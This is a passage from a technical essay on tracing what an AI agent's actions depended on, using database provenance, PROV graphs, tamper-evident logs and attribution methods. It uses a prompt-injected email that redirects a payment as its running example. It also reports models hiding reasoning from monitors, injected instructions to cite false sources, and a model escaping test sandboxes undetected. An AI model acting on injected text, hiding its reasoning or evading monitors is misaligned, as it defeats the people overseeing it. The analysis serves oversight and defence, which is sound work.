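Suppose the company has paid Acme $1,200 and $800, recorded in two rows with provenance p and q, and a query returns the total. An annotation on the result row can show whether the row exists, but the total also depends on which payments are present. With n payments, there can be up to 2ⁿ different totals, each needing its own row and annotation. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011), Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen prove that annotations on rows alone cannot handle totals while preserving both the evaluation theorem and the usual behavior of ordinary tables.

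The solution is to annotate the value as well. The total becomes the expression p⊗1200 + q⊗800, where ⊗ attaches an annotation to a number, and stays in this form until p and q have values. If the $1,200 payment was version B's and the email turns out to be forged, p becomes 0 and the total becomes 800. These expressions grow only polynomially with the size of the database. The method also covers minimum and maximum, but not averages.

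Conditions on such values, which SQL puts in a HAVING clause, are harder to handle. Suppose the company requires approval from at least two of three managers, whose approvals are annotated a₁, a₂ and a₃. The 2011 method can only record this condition as a formal expression, [a₁⊗1 + a₂⊗1 + a₃⊗1 ≥ 2]. In many semirings, including the Boolean functions used in probability calculations, that expression never simplifies to an ordinary annotation.

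Sen, Karmakar and colleagues found a way to evaluate these conditions in every commutative semiring with monus, and for any aggregate function, including averages. They go through every non-empty subset of the rows that meets the condition. For each subset, they multiply the annotations of the rows in it by a factor for the absence of the others, and then they add up the results. The subset with the first two approvals, for example, contributes a₁ · a₂ · (1 ⊖ a₃). For Boolean functions, the sum simplifies to

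a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃,

which is what one would expect from "at least two of three". The same formula holds for trust scores. If the approvals score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the condition scores 0.8, because the best pair is as trustworthy as its weaker member.

A programmer could also write "at least two" without counting, by joining the table of approvals with itself. The two forms have the same provenance if the semiring satisfies 1 + a = 1 and multiplication distributes over monus, though "at least" conditions need only the first property. The paper gives counterexamples for semirings that lack one of the properties, so in those semirings the provenance depends on how the programmer wrote the condition.

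The calculation can also be slow, since a group of n rows has 2ⁿ subsets. For Boolean functions and for polynomials, there is a fixed query for which even deciding whether the provenance is non-zero is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Common cases are easier. For example, for "at least k" with a fixed k, in semirings where 1 + a = 1, it is enough to check the subsets with exactly k rows.

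### Size and working systems

Multiplying out a polynomial can make it much longer. Suppose a report depends on 20 payments, and the amount of each could come from either of two documents. The factored form (i₁ + e₁)(i₂ + e₂)…(i₂₀ + e₂₀) has 40 variables. Multiplied out, it has 2²⁰ monomials, more than a million. Long agent runs could easily produce such products, because each step builds on earlier ones.

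Provenance systems therefore store circuits, which are graphs whose leaves are input rows and whose inner nodes, called gates, are additions and multiplications. When several results depend on the same intermediate result, they point to the same gate, so the system stores it only once. A program can compute a trust score by visiting each gate once, without multiplying out the polynomial. Listing every derivation still takes time that grows with the length of the list.

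ProvSQL, an extension of the PostgreSQL database, works this way. Senellart and his colleagues began developing it in 2016, and Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, describe its support for duplicates, difference and aggregation. When a user turns on provenance for a table, ProvSQL adds a column with a random identifier for each row. According to ProvSQL's *Querying with Provenance*, the extension then intercepts each query on that table and rewrites it before it runs, so that every result also has an identifier, which points to a gate in the circuit. For version A, the gate would multiply u, v and the sum of i and e. To get a trust score, the user supplies a table of scores for the input rows and chooses the semiring.

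In 2024 Senellart thought that ProvSQL was unlikely to support recursive queries in the near future. ProvSQL's *Changelog* (2026) records that the October 2026 release does support them, even on data with loops like the transfer above. The release stores a system of equations and solves it with a method suited to the chosen semiring, or rejects the request if it has no such method. It also handles rankings and can return the set of clearances at which a user may see a row, the fix that Amsterdamer and colleagues proposed for secrecy levels.

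Before that release, the developers ran ProvSQL on thousands of real SQL queries and compared its answers with PostgreSQL's for different combinations of present and absent rows. They found wrong answers as well as crashes. In one case, if a view (a stored query) had been created before tracking was turned on for its tables, queries that used it could return results with no provenance and no warning. An overseer could easily mistake the missing provenance for evidence that a result didn't depend on a tracked row. ProvSQL now rejects queries it can't track and gives a reason, and it warns when it treats part of a query as plain data. Users can set it to reject those queries too.

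If Acme's directory entry were in a PostgreSQL table, ProvSQL could record the provenance of the agent's lookup, and the harness could store the identifier with the tool result. But the model receives the row as text in its context. ProvSQL works by rewriting queries, so it can't record the step from that text to the payment, which isn't a query.

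## Recording an agent's run as a provenance graph

The harness can log a model call's inputs and outputs, but not what happens inside the call. A provenance graph built from this log links each step to the items it used and the items it produced. Several systems that build these graphs for AI agents start from PROV, a general standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013.

### The PROV standard

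Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an email.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as a database lookup.
- An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or a running program, so in the payment example the user and the company are PROV agents as well as the AI agent.

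Because entities have fixed aspects, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. Likewise, the directory row that the agent read and a later, corrected version would be two entities, so the correction doesn't change the record of what the agent read.

Three relations connect these nodes. An activity *used* an entity if it started using it, and the entity can't have affected the activity before then. An activity *generated* an entity if it finished producing it. One entity was *derived* from another if it is a transformation of it, an update of it or something new built from it.

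An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. For a derivation, PROV also requires that the first entity had some influence on the second, and it leaves that judgment to whoever writes the record. For a database query, the rules in the previous sections determine whether there was any influence. For a model call, PROV provides an edge to record that the output was derived from an input, but no way to determine whether it was.

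### Model calls and tool calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents built on language models. Each tool run and each model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the AI agent. The graph also stores the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature (how random the output is). Another PROV relation, "was informed by", links a tool run to the model calls whose results it relied on. To collect this data, a developer adds a line to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper that records them.

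Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, another program scores them, and a tool asks the language model GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. An engineer can use the graph to look up the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, or to trace a faulty choice back to the sensor data and forward to later layers. Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They did not test whether the graph's edges matched what GPT-4o's choices depended on.

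The payment example makes a small graph of the same kind. It has four model calls, because the model has to request each tool separately:

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | u | Request to look up Acme |
| Directory lookup | The lookup request | v |
| Model call 2 | u, v | Request to open the invoice |
| Opening the invoice | The invoice request | i |
| Model call 3 | u, v, i | Request to open the email |
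| Opening the email | The email request | e |
| Model call 4 | u, v, i, e | Request to pay |
| Payment | The payment request | Confirmation from the bank |

(The table leaves out the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model's own earlier requests, which are also in the context.)

Versions A and B have the same nodes and edges, and differ only in the account number in the payment request and the text of the email. In both, following the edges back from the payment leads to u, v, i and e. Souza and colleagues call the result of such a search the "complete lineage" of a decision, but as database researchers define lineage, version B's is {u, i, e}, which leaves out the directory row, v.

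If an agent works in one growing conversation, this search returns nearly everything that happened before the payment, so the graph is hardly more selective than the log. The graph is more useful when different steps have different contexts. If a second agent paid another vendor an hour later and none of its inputs came from e, its payment would have no path back to e, and the overseer could leave that payment alone.

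Even that benefit disappears if the edges only record order. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra (2026) build a PROV graph for a programming agent and link each action to its immediate predecessor with "was informed by". They call the result a causal chain, but in PROV the relation means that one activity used something the other generated, which needn't be true of consecutive actions. Unlike Souza and colleagues' graph, theirs includes actions that a policy blocked, each with the policy's identifier and the reason. If a rule had stopped the payment to 9083, the overseer could find out which rule it was.

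### Nine relations and three origins

The relations "used", "generated" and "derived" leave out much of what an overseer wants to know, such as whether the invoice justified the amount. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and related topics and arrived at nine relations. The last column of this table shows where each kind of edge can come from.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Origin |
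|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness gave an item to a step | Model call 4 used v | Logged |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The lookup generated v | Logged |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected row replaces v | Logged or inferred |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | 9083 was copied from e | Inferred or declared |
| Depend-on | Without the item, the step would have gone differently | The choice of 9083 depended on e | Inferred |
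| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | u caused the payment | Logged or inferred |
| Support | One item's content justifies a claim or a step | i justifies paying $1,200 | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | Two items can't both be true | v and e, if Acme has only one account | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate | Later information makes a claim, memory or step unusable | A fraud warning cancels a planned payment | Inferred or declared |

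Logged edges come directly from the harness. Inferred edges are judgments that a person, a model or a test makes afterwards. Declared edges are the agent's own statements, such as a citation. Wang and colleagues want every edge labeled with its origin, because a reader can check a logged edge against the log, while an inferred edge may be wrong. For the same reason, they object to a single accuracy figure for a graph that contains both kinds. Timestamps should record order in time, which is not one of the nine relations.

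Distinguishing Support from Depend-on separates two attacks that could have produced version B. Support is judged as if an item's content were true. So if the email falsely states that Acme's account is 9083, it supports the payment, and the remedy is to check the statement. If the email only tells the agent to send the money to 9083, the payment depends on the email, but nothing in the email justifies the payment.

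Derive is the closest of the nine to where-provenance, especially if the graph has a separate node for each argument of a call. Agent-Sentry, for example, tracks the sources of individual arguments. Wu and colleagues reconstruct such links from ordinary logs. Their program adds an edge when a later call contains an identifier, such as a file name or web address, from an earlier result. It treats weaker matches, such as shared values, only as candidates. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, but the program rejects any change that would make a step depend on a later one. It keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct. For the payment, it would find the same matches as the overseer's text search.

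### Why "used" can be logged and "depended on" cannot

The harness put the email in the context of model call 4, so it can log that the call used the email. A more detailed log of the run would not show whether the call's output depended on the email, because that requires knowing what the model would have produced if the email had been missing or had other contents.

Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want an auditable agent to log ordinary steps rather than every token (a small piece of text that a model processes). The money is better spent on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for the people who judge whether one item supports another. A step may use ten items but depend on only one, and replays can show which.

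Replaying a run with one input removed at a time can mislead the overseer, however. In version A, with the dependencies stipulated in the example, she would find that the call depended on u and v but on neither document, because each document can supply the amount when the other is missing.

She could instead look for a minimal set of edges that is enough to explain the payment. This is one of the standards Wang and colleagues consider for judging whether a graph is correct. Version A has two of these sets, called minimal witnesses: {u, v, i} and {u, v, e}. A graph that contains only one of them omits the alternative explanation, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

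### Why a model's stated reasoning is only a declaration

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning doesn't establish what their actions depended on. Suppose that in version B the model writes that it is paying the account on file for Acme. The harness can log that the model wrote this sentence, but not that the sentence is true. Wang and colleagues describe the reasoning as something the model emitted, not an observation of the computation behind the output. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

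In this case the overseer can catch the error, because 9083 isn't the number on file. If the model in version A wrote that it took the amount from the invoice, the overseer couldn't tell from the contents whether that was true, because the email states the same amount.

Recent tests give more reason for caution. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition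 student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Choosing between two account numbers is much easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could probably make the choice without writing about it. The email may therefore have determined which account the model chose even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. The test of omissions is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the models had explicit instructions to omit something and AISI has no figures on how often they do so without such instructions.

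OpenAI's researchers expect the problem to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they studied the same two abilities, which they regard as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Later reinforcement learning, or training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes.

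The written reasoning is still worth recording, because a monitor that checks only actions also misses things. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

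### From a graph to a polynomial

Like lineage, the graph doesn't show whether two inputs are alternatives or both necessary, even if the overseer knew exactly which inputs mattered and removed all the other edges. Version A's payment would then have edges to u, v, i and e, and so would a payment under the strict policy, which requires the invoice and the email to agree.

ProvSQL's circuits avoid this problem by marking every inner node as an addition or a multiplication, and the same marks would work here. For version A, one adds a node for the amount, marks it "+" and connects it to i and e. The payment's node gets the mark "×" and edges to u, v and the amount. Working from the inputs to the payment gives

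u · v · (i + e) = uvi + uve.

For version B, the payment's node has edges to u, e and the amount, which gives

u · e · (i + e) = uei + ue².

The email now has two paths to the payment, one through the account and one through the amount. The derivation that uses both is ue².

But an agent's log doesn't contain the information needed to build the "+" node, which joins alternative derivations of the same result. A database system that tracks provenance works out every derivation of a result, including redundant ones. An agent produces one payment request, and in Wang and colleagues' graphs each item has at most one generating step per run. The log doesn't record any other way the model might have arrived at the same request.

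If the overseer has only the "used" edges and no marks, she has to guess how the inputs combine. Treating every input as necessary gives the product uvie for both versions, which has the same effect as taint marking. Treating the inputs as alternatives gives u + v + i + e and, with the earlier trust scores, a score of 1, as though the user's request alone could justify the account and the amount. The product is clearly the safer guess, although it would make her reverse version A's payment if e were forged.

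Research on scientific workflows has dealt with a similar problem. A workflow is a set of programs, called modules, that pass data to one another. Some modules are black boxes, meaning their workings are unknown. Researchers usually assume that every output of a black box depends on all its inputs, which corresponds to the product. If a module is a known query, a system can use the query's polynomial instead.

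An agent's run can combine the two. Suppose the directory row v is itself the result of a query that merged matching entries from two business registers, d₁ and d₂. Then v has the polynomial d₁ + d₂. With the model as a black box, the payment's polynomial is

u · (d₁ + d₂) · i · e.

If d₁ turns out to be unreliable, the payment still has a derivation through d₂. The graph can therefore preserve alternative derivations that arise in ordinary code, and loses only those that arise inside the model call.

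The black-box assumption is a much bigger problem for agents than for workflows, though, because a workflow's designer typically connects each module to the few inputs it needs, while a harness gives the model the whole conversation. Also, a model can give different outputs for the same context, so the run shows only that u, v, i and e were enough on one occasion, whereas a database witness is enough every time.

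### Who can alter the record

The company that runs the agent usually holds the log and could edit, truncate or reorder it. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for debugging, where the same people write and read the log, but not for an audit by outsiders. An agent with permission to write to its own log files could also alter them.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string, its hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible. The harness computes a hash for each entry xₙ together with the previous hash:

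hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)

The payment log has five entries. If someone changes the fourth, the email, then both h₄ and h₅ change. The company could recompute both, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else already holds a copy of h₅. That copy also shows if someone has removed entries from the end of the log, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The harness digitally signs an entry to show that it came from the holder of a secret key, but a company that has the key can still sign a false log. Attestation adds evidence, often from a secure chip, about which software was running, so an auditor can check that the harness was the approved version.

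Wang and colleagues reviewed observability and provenance systems, including PROV-AGENT, and found no mention of signing, attestation or other protection against tampering in the systems' descriptions. Some of the systems may have protection that their descriptions omit, but an auditor can't assume it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that, to keep contents confidential, it may be enough to protect the graph's structure (its nodes, edges and order). This would reveal deleted or reordered entries. It would not be enough for the payment, because versions A and B have the same structure, so someone could replace 9083 with 4471 unnoticed. The protected record therefore also needs hashes of the contents. A four-digit account number has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who has its hash could find the number by hashing them all, unless the harness adds a secret random value before hashing.

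None of these methods makes the edges correct. If an analyst wrongly infers that the payment depended on the invoice, a signature proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed.

### The privacy cost of full records

A full record of an agent's run may contain personal data, confidential documents, passwords and everything the agent has stored in memory. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the record and limiting how long anyone keeps it. They note that removing sensitive material can also remove what an auditor needs to check.

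Aryan and Ekaputra's system stores a marker in place of each sensitive value, so a reader can see that something is missing but not what it was. If the account number in version B were replaced this way, the overseer could no longer match it to the email. A replay requires the full text that the model received. If the company deletes the email after 30 days and keeps only its hash and the secret random value, the overseer can still check whether a copy from the sender is the email the agent read, but she can't replay the original run to test whether the payment depended on it until somebody produces a copy.

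## What a language model's output depends on

A log can't show which parts of the context a model's request depended on, so an overseer has to assume the dependencies or estimate them. The simplest assumption is that the output depends on every part of the context, as researchers assume of the inputs to black boxes in scientific workflows.

### Counting everything in the context

A label marks how secret or trustworthy a piece of data is. Costa and colleagues label every message in an agent's conversation and combine labels with an operation called join, written ⊔. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", joining is the same as taint marking. For secrecy, a label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people in both sets.

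If the context of a model call contains the items x₁, …, xₙ, the output gets the label

label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

A tool call takes the label of the model output that requested it. The tool's result takes the join of that label with the labels of any data the tool read. Suppose that everything in the payment example is trusted except the outside email:

| Model call | Context | Request | Label of the request |
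|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | Look up Acme | Trusted |
| 2 | u, v | Open the invoice | Trusted |
| 3 | u, v, i | Open the email | Trusted |
| 4 | u, v, i, e | Pay | Untrusted |

The labels are the same in versions A and B. The email also stays in the conversation, so every later request is untrusted too. If the user next asks the agent to pay the rent, the request to look up the landlord is untrusted, so the directory row it returns is untrusted, and so is the rent payment. Security researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (2026), which describes a labeling system for agents, gives the general property that each new item can leave a run's label unchanged or make it more restrictive, but can never relax it. If the company allows payments only when the request is trusted, the agent can't pay anything for the rest of the conversation.

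The rule is safe because the context contains everything the model receives during the run, so the join includes the label of any input that affected the output. The inputs must be labelled correctly, however, and the rule would not catch a forged directory row that the company had marked as trusted. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove also covers only data that flows directly into a tool call, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about confidential data.

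*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes finding a more precise rule for language models as an open problem, and treats the join as the only safe assumption for now. How much the join overstates the output's dependence on its inputs varies by application. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model calls in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. They count an input as reaching the output if the output visibly reflects it, either because the model copied or reworked its content or because the content settled a decision. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so the join was wrong about those. The unused share is probably larger for agents, because their conversations accumulate material from earlier steps and tasks, whereas these programs fill in a prompt written for one purpose.

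### Asking the model for its sources

One way to narrow down the inputs an output may depend on is to ask the model which ones it used. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) gave models a document with numbered sentences, a question and its answer, and asked which sentences contributed to the answer. They then asked the question again with only those sentences as context. Over five collections of 500 questions each, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer as before in about 65% of cases, GPT-4o in about 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in about 53%.

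Some of these failures may be mild, because a model can name the sentence that contains the answer but leave out an earlier one it needs to interpret that sentence. In one document, people understood that "we employed 29,239 people" was about Amazon, while the model needed a previous sentence with the company's name. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

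A newer test is also discouraging about small models. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, whether each input had reached the output. It answered yes about 99% of the time, which is hardly better than assuming that every input had. Three much larger models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, agreed well when they judged other models' outputs, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were looking for visible traces of an input in another model's output, not reporting on their own computation.

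Training can make a model much better at citing. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools to answer questions about images. For each sentence of its answer, the model also writes a record that identifies a tool result, the relevant part of it, and whether the sentence quotes that part, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker then tests whether the cited tool call exists, whether the cited material is authentic and whether it supports the sentence in the way recorded. During reinforcement learning, the model gets no reward if the answer is wrong or any record fails a check. If the answer is correct and every record passes, the reward is larger when the records cite a larger share of the model's tool calls.

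After this training, 93.6% of answers passed the traceability checks, up from 77.5% after the first stage, in which the model only imitated examples. The records scored 90.5% on F1, which combines the share of the model's citations that were right with the share of the right citations that it found. Compared with a version trained on tool use without citations, the model also gave more correct answers and made fewer tool calls (3,486 against 4,949 on the test set).

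For the payment, these checks would automate a comparison the overseer can already make between the model's statements and the documents. They would catch a false claim about the source of the account number, but not one about the source of the amount. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish that the evidence supports the claim, not that the model used that evidence. The training rewards citations that pass the checks, and a model can learn to produce those without changing how it chooses its answers.

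An attacker can also interfere with self-reports by injecting text that instructs the model to cite the wrong source, as *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, the email in version B could contain instructions to pay 9083 and cite the directory as the source.

### Removing inputs and sharing the credit

Attribution methods score how much each input influenced a model's output, and they don't rely on the model's self-reports. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one can remove an input and measure how much the probability of the recorded output falls.

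In version A, the invoice and the email would both score zero, for the same reason that replays with one input removed can mislead the overseer. Xu and colleagues prove that if the output depends only on whether at least one of several interchangeable copies is present, removing a single copy never has an effect. They also tested this by adding two extra copies of an input to a prompt. Removal scores ranked the real input above an unrelated one 93–97% of the time without the extra copies, but only 54–69% of the time with them, where guessing would give 50%.

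Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit among such inputs. A set of inputs scores 1 if it is enough to produce the recorded payment and 0 if it isn't. If the inputs are added to an empty context one at a time, in random order, the Shapley value of an input is the average change in score when it is added. If the model has exactly the dependencies that the example stipulates, adding the invoice in version A raises the score only when u and v are already in the context and e is not. That is true of 2 of the 24 possible orders, so the invoice's Shapley value is 1/12.

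| Input | Version A, effect of removal | Version A, Shapley value | Version B, effect of removal | Version B, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 5/12 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v | 1 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| i | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the strict policy, where the invoice and the email must agree, all four inputs would have a value of 1/4. Shapley values can therefore show that inputs are alternatives, though one number per input doesn't show which inputs work together. They also take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the context. That means 16 results for the payment and more than a million for 20 inputs. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that even TracLLM, a method designed to reduce this computation, took more than 100 seconds per output.

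### Reading the model's internals

Anyone with access to the model's internal computation can avoid most of these reruns. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, several components called attention heads mix in information from earlier tokens. Each head's attention weights show how much each earlier token contributes.

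AttnTrace uses these weights to find the texts that led to an output that someone has already recognized as malicious. It scores each text by the attention weights from the output to the text's tokens, counting only the few highest because the rest are mostly noise. When several texts could each have produced the output, the attention is divided among them and each one gets a low score. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context, which are less likely to contain all the competing texts, and averages the scores. In one experiment, an attacker planted five texts for each question, and 95% of the texts that AttnTrace ranked in the top five were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM. AttnTrace took only about 10 seconds per output.

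AttnTrace returns a fixed number of texts whether or not anything is wrong, so a text's high rank is not evidence of fraud. AttnTrace can still help an investigator who already knows that a payment was fraudulent.

Xu and colleagues proved, with a check in Lean, that a very small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only through later tokens' attention to it. Attention is still an unreliable guide to whether the model uses an input. A head can attend strongly to an input and pass nothing on. It can also give an input almost no weight (about two billionths in one constructed example) even though a large change to that input would reverse the output. This is possible because the input's content helps to set its own weight.

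Another approach measures how much the output probabilities change when the numbers that represent an input change slightly. *GIF* (2026) proposes this as a finer-grained alternative to marking an entire prompt as trusted or untrusted. However, Xu and colleagues prove that such measures shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of its output, even if the input determines that output. For example, a model that copies an account number may well be almost certain of each digit. Such certainty is common. Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in about one output in five.

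Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, uses a language model's attention to estimate which inputs its output depends on. It runs the language model once on the recorded prompt and output, measures how much every head attends to each input, and combines the measurements in a simple statistical model. Xu and colleagues trained the statistical model on thousands of examples that the three large models had labeled, and set its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen fraction of real dependencies on average. With that limit at 1%, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the inputs that the join wrongly counts as dependencies, compared with between 22% and 38% for the best competing method for each model. With duplicated content, Sightline ranked the real input above an unrelated one at least 99% of the time. It takes a fifth of a second or less per call.

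The 1% limit is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker chooses what to write, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for an email written to deceive the tool. Even a 1% error rate adds up over a long run. If Sightline missed each real dependency with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of missing at least one in a run with 40 of them would be about one third (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

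The four models tested are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. For a closed model, whose internals are unavailable, Sightline runs an open model on the recorded text and uses that model's attention instead. When the four small models were substituted for one another, this worked about as well as using a model's own attention, but they may be poor substitutes for a much larger model.

Sightline is meant to detect whether an input reached the output, which is close to lineage. In version A, the amount visibly reflects both the invoice and the email, so even a perfect score would include both without showing that they are alternatives.

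### Finding a part of the context that is enough

BLIP, Lin and colleagues' system, treats the model as a black box and searches for something closer to a witness, namely a small part of the text from which the model gives the same answer.

Let L(T, Q) be model L's answer to question Q given the text T, a sequence of sentences. A part P of the text is a verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). For answers with a fixed format, equivalent can mean identical. For other answers, a second model judges whether the two mean the same. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labeled pairs of sentences.

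Lin and colleagues call a verifiable provenance minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller part of it gives the answer. A strictly minimal provenance therefore corresponds to a minimal witness in database theory. A provenance that is only minimal may still contain a smaller witness, but reaching it requires removing several sentences together.

Testing all the subsets of n sentences would take 2ⁿ model calls. BLIP prunes the text roughly and then refines what is left:

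1. It splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer.
2. It adds blocks in that order until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the number of top-ranked blocks it needs.
3. It goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one that the answer can do without. If many sentences remain, it tries to delete two at once, then four and so on, and returns to one after a failure.
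4. It repeats step 3 until a whole pass deletes nothing.

In its last pass, BLIP tries to remove each remaining sentence and fails every time, so the result is always minimal. On three of the collections, the result averaged between 3% and 8% of the text. With the recommended settings, the search cost only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as asking the original question, partly because providers charge less for the start of a prompt they have just processed. On two collections of questions about tables, where the correct source rows were known, BLIP found exactly those rows for at least 96% of the questions.

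For the payment, the user's request u serves as the question, which BLIP never removes. The text consists of v, i and e, in the order in which the agent read them. Suppose that each is a single sentence, that all three remain after pruning, and that the model behaves as the example stipulates. In version A, the refinement deletes the email e first, because the invoice i also gives the amount. It then has to keep i and v, so the result, together with the request, is {u, v, i}. If the agent had opened the email before the invoice, BLIP would have deleted the invoice and returned {u, v, e}. The order of reading alone would determine whether the overseer sees a trusted document or an untrusted one. In version B, BLIP keeps e and deletes i and v, and the result is {u, e}, the payment's only minimal witness.

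BLIP can also search for several minimal provenances by repeatedly splitting the text in two and testing the pieces. This would not find {u, v, e} in version A, because the directory row and the email are at opposite ends of the text, so no smaller piece contains both.

A minimal provenance can also reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year in which a paper appeared. One of the minimal provenances is an entry in the paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year. They leave it to a person to notice that this entry doesn't support the answer.

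Averages cause a similar problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and the average of 3 alone is also 3, so {3} is a minimal provenance for the answer. The lineage of an average, by contrast, includes every row. If the company discovered that the 5 was forged, someone relying on {3} would conclude that the answer was unaffected, but the corrected average is 2.5. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend their definition mainly for questions that resemble monotone queries.

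### When more context changes the answer

A witness for a monotone query remains a witness whatever else is in the database. Lin and colleagues ask whether models behave the same way, and call a task strongly monotone if adding sentences to a verifiable provenance always gives another verifiable provenance. For such a task, any minimal provenance P is also strictly minimal. If P contained a smaller sufficient part, one could remove a sentence outside that part and still get the answer, so P would not be minimal.

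A task is weakly monotone if, from any verifiable provenance, there is at least one way to add sentences one at a time, up to the full text, so that every set along the way reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues state as a theorem that in weakly monotone tasks, too, every minimal provenance is strictly minimal. Their proof assumes that a minimal provenance P contains a smaller sufficient part P′ and follows such a sequence of additions from P′ up to P. The last set before P lacks just one of P's sentences and still gives the answer, so P wasn't minimal.

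The definition, however, promises a route from P′ to the full text, which need not pass through P. Take a text with four sentences, and suppose that the answer comes back from the full text and from these parts only:

{s₁}, {s₁, s₄}, {s₁, s₂, s₄}, {s₁, s₂, s₃}

Each of them has a route to the full text, so the task is weakly monotone. But removing any single sentence from {s₁, s₂, s₃} makes it insufficient, even though s₁ alone is sufficient. If BLIP's refinement started from the full text, it would delete s₄ first and then get stuck at {s₁, s₂, s₃}. The theorem does hold if, whenever one sufficient set contains another, there is a route between them.

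That makes the evidence for strong monotonicity more important. Lin and colleagues took a minimal provenance for each question, made 100 larger sets by adding other sentences from the document at random, and checked how many gave the same answer. On average, 91% of the larger sets did so for GPT-4o mini, 94% for GPT-4o and 88% for Gemini 2 Flash. They present these figures as percentages of strongly monotone tasks, but a task with a single failure among its 100 sets is not strongly monotone, so the percentage of strongly monotone tasks could be much lower. For weak monotonicity, they searched for one route from each minimal provenance to the full text and found it in 97–99% of cases.

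Randomness in the models' outputs explains little of this. When the models were set to choose the most probable token each time, at least 97% of repeated runs, on average, gave equivalent answers. An agent run at a higher temperature would vary more.

These results come from the same older models and from ordinary documents, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, that nobody wrote to mislead a model. Security depends on how models handle documents written by an attacker. Suppose the model would pay 4471 if it had only the request, the directory row and the invoice, so {u, v, i} is enough for pay(4471, 1200). Adding version B's email replaces that call with pay(9083, 1200). A monotone query could have added a second payment when given the email, but it could not have withdrawn the first. A prompt injection that replaces the agent's intended action is therefore a failure of monotonicity,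 and an average over harmless documents doesn't show how often an attacker could cause one.
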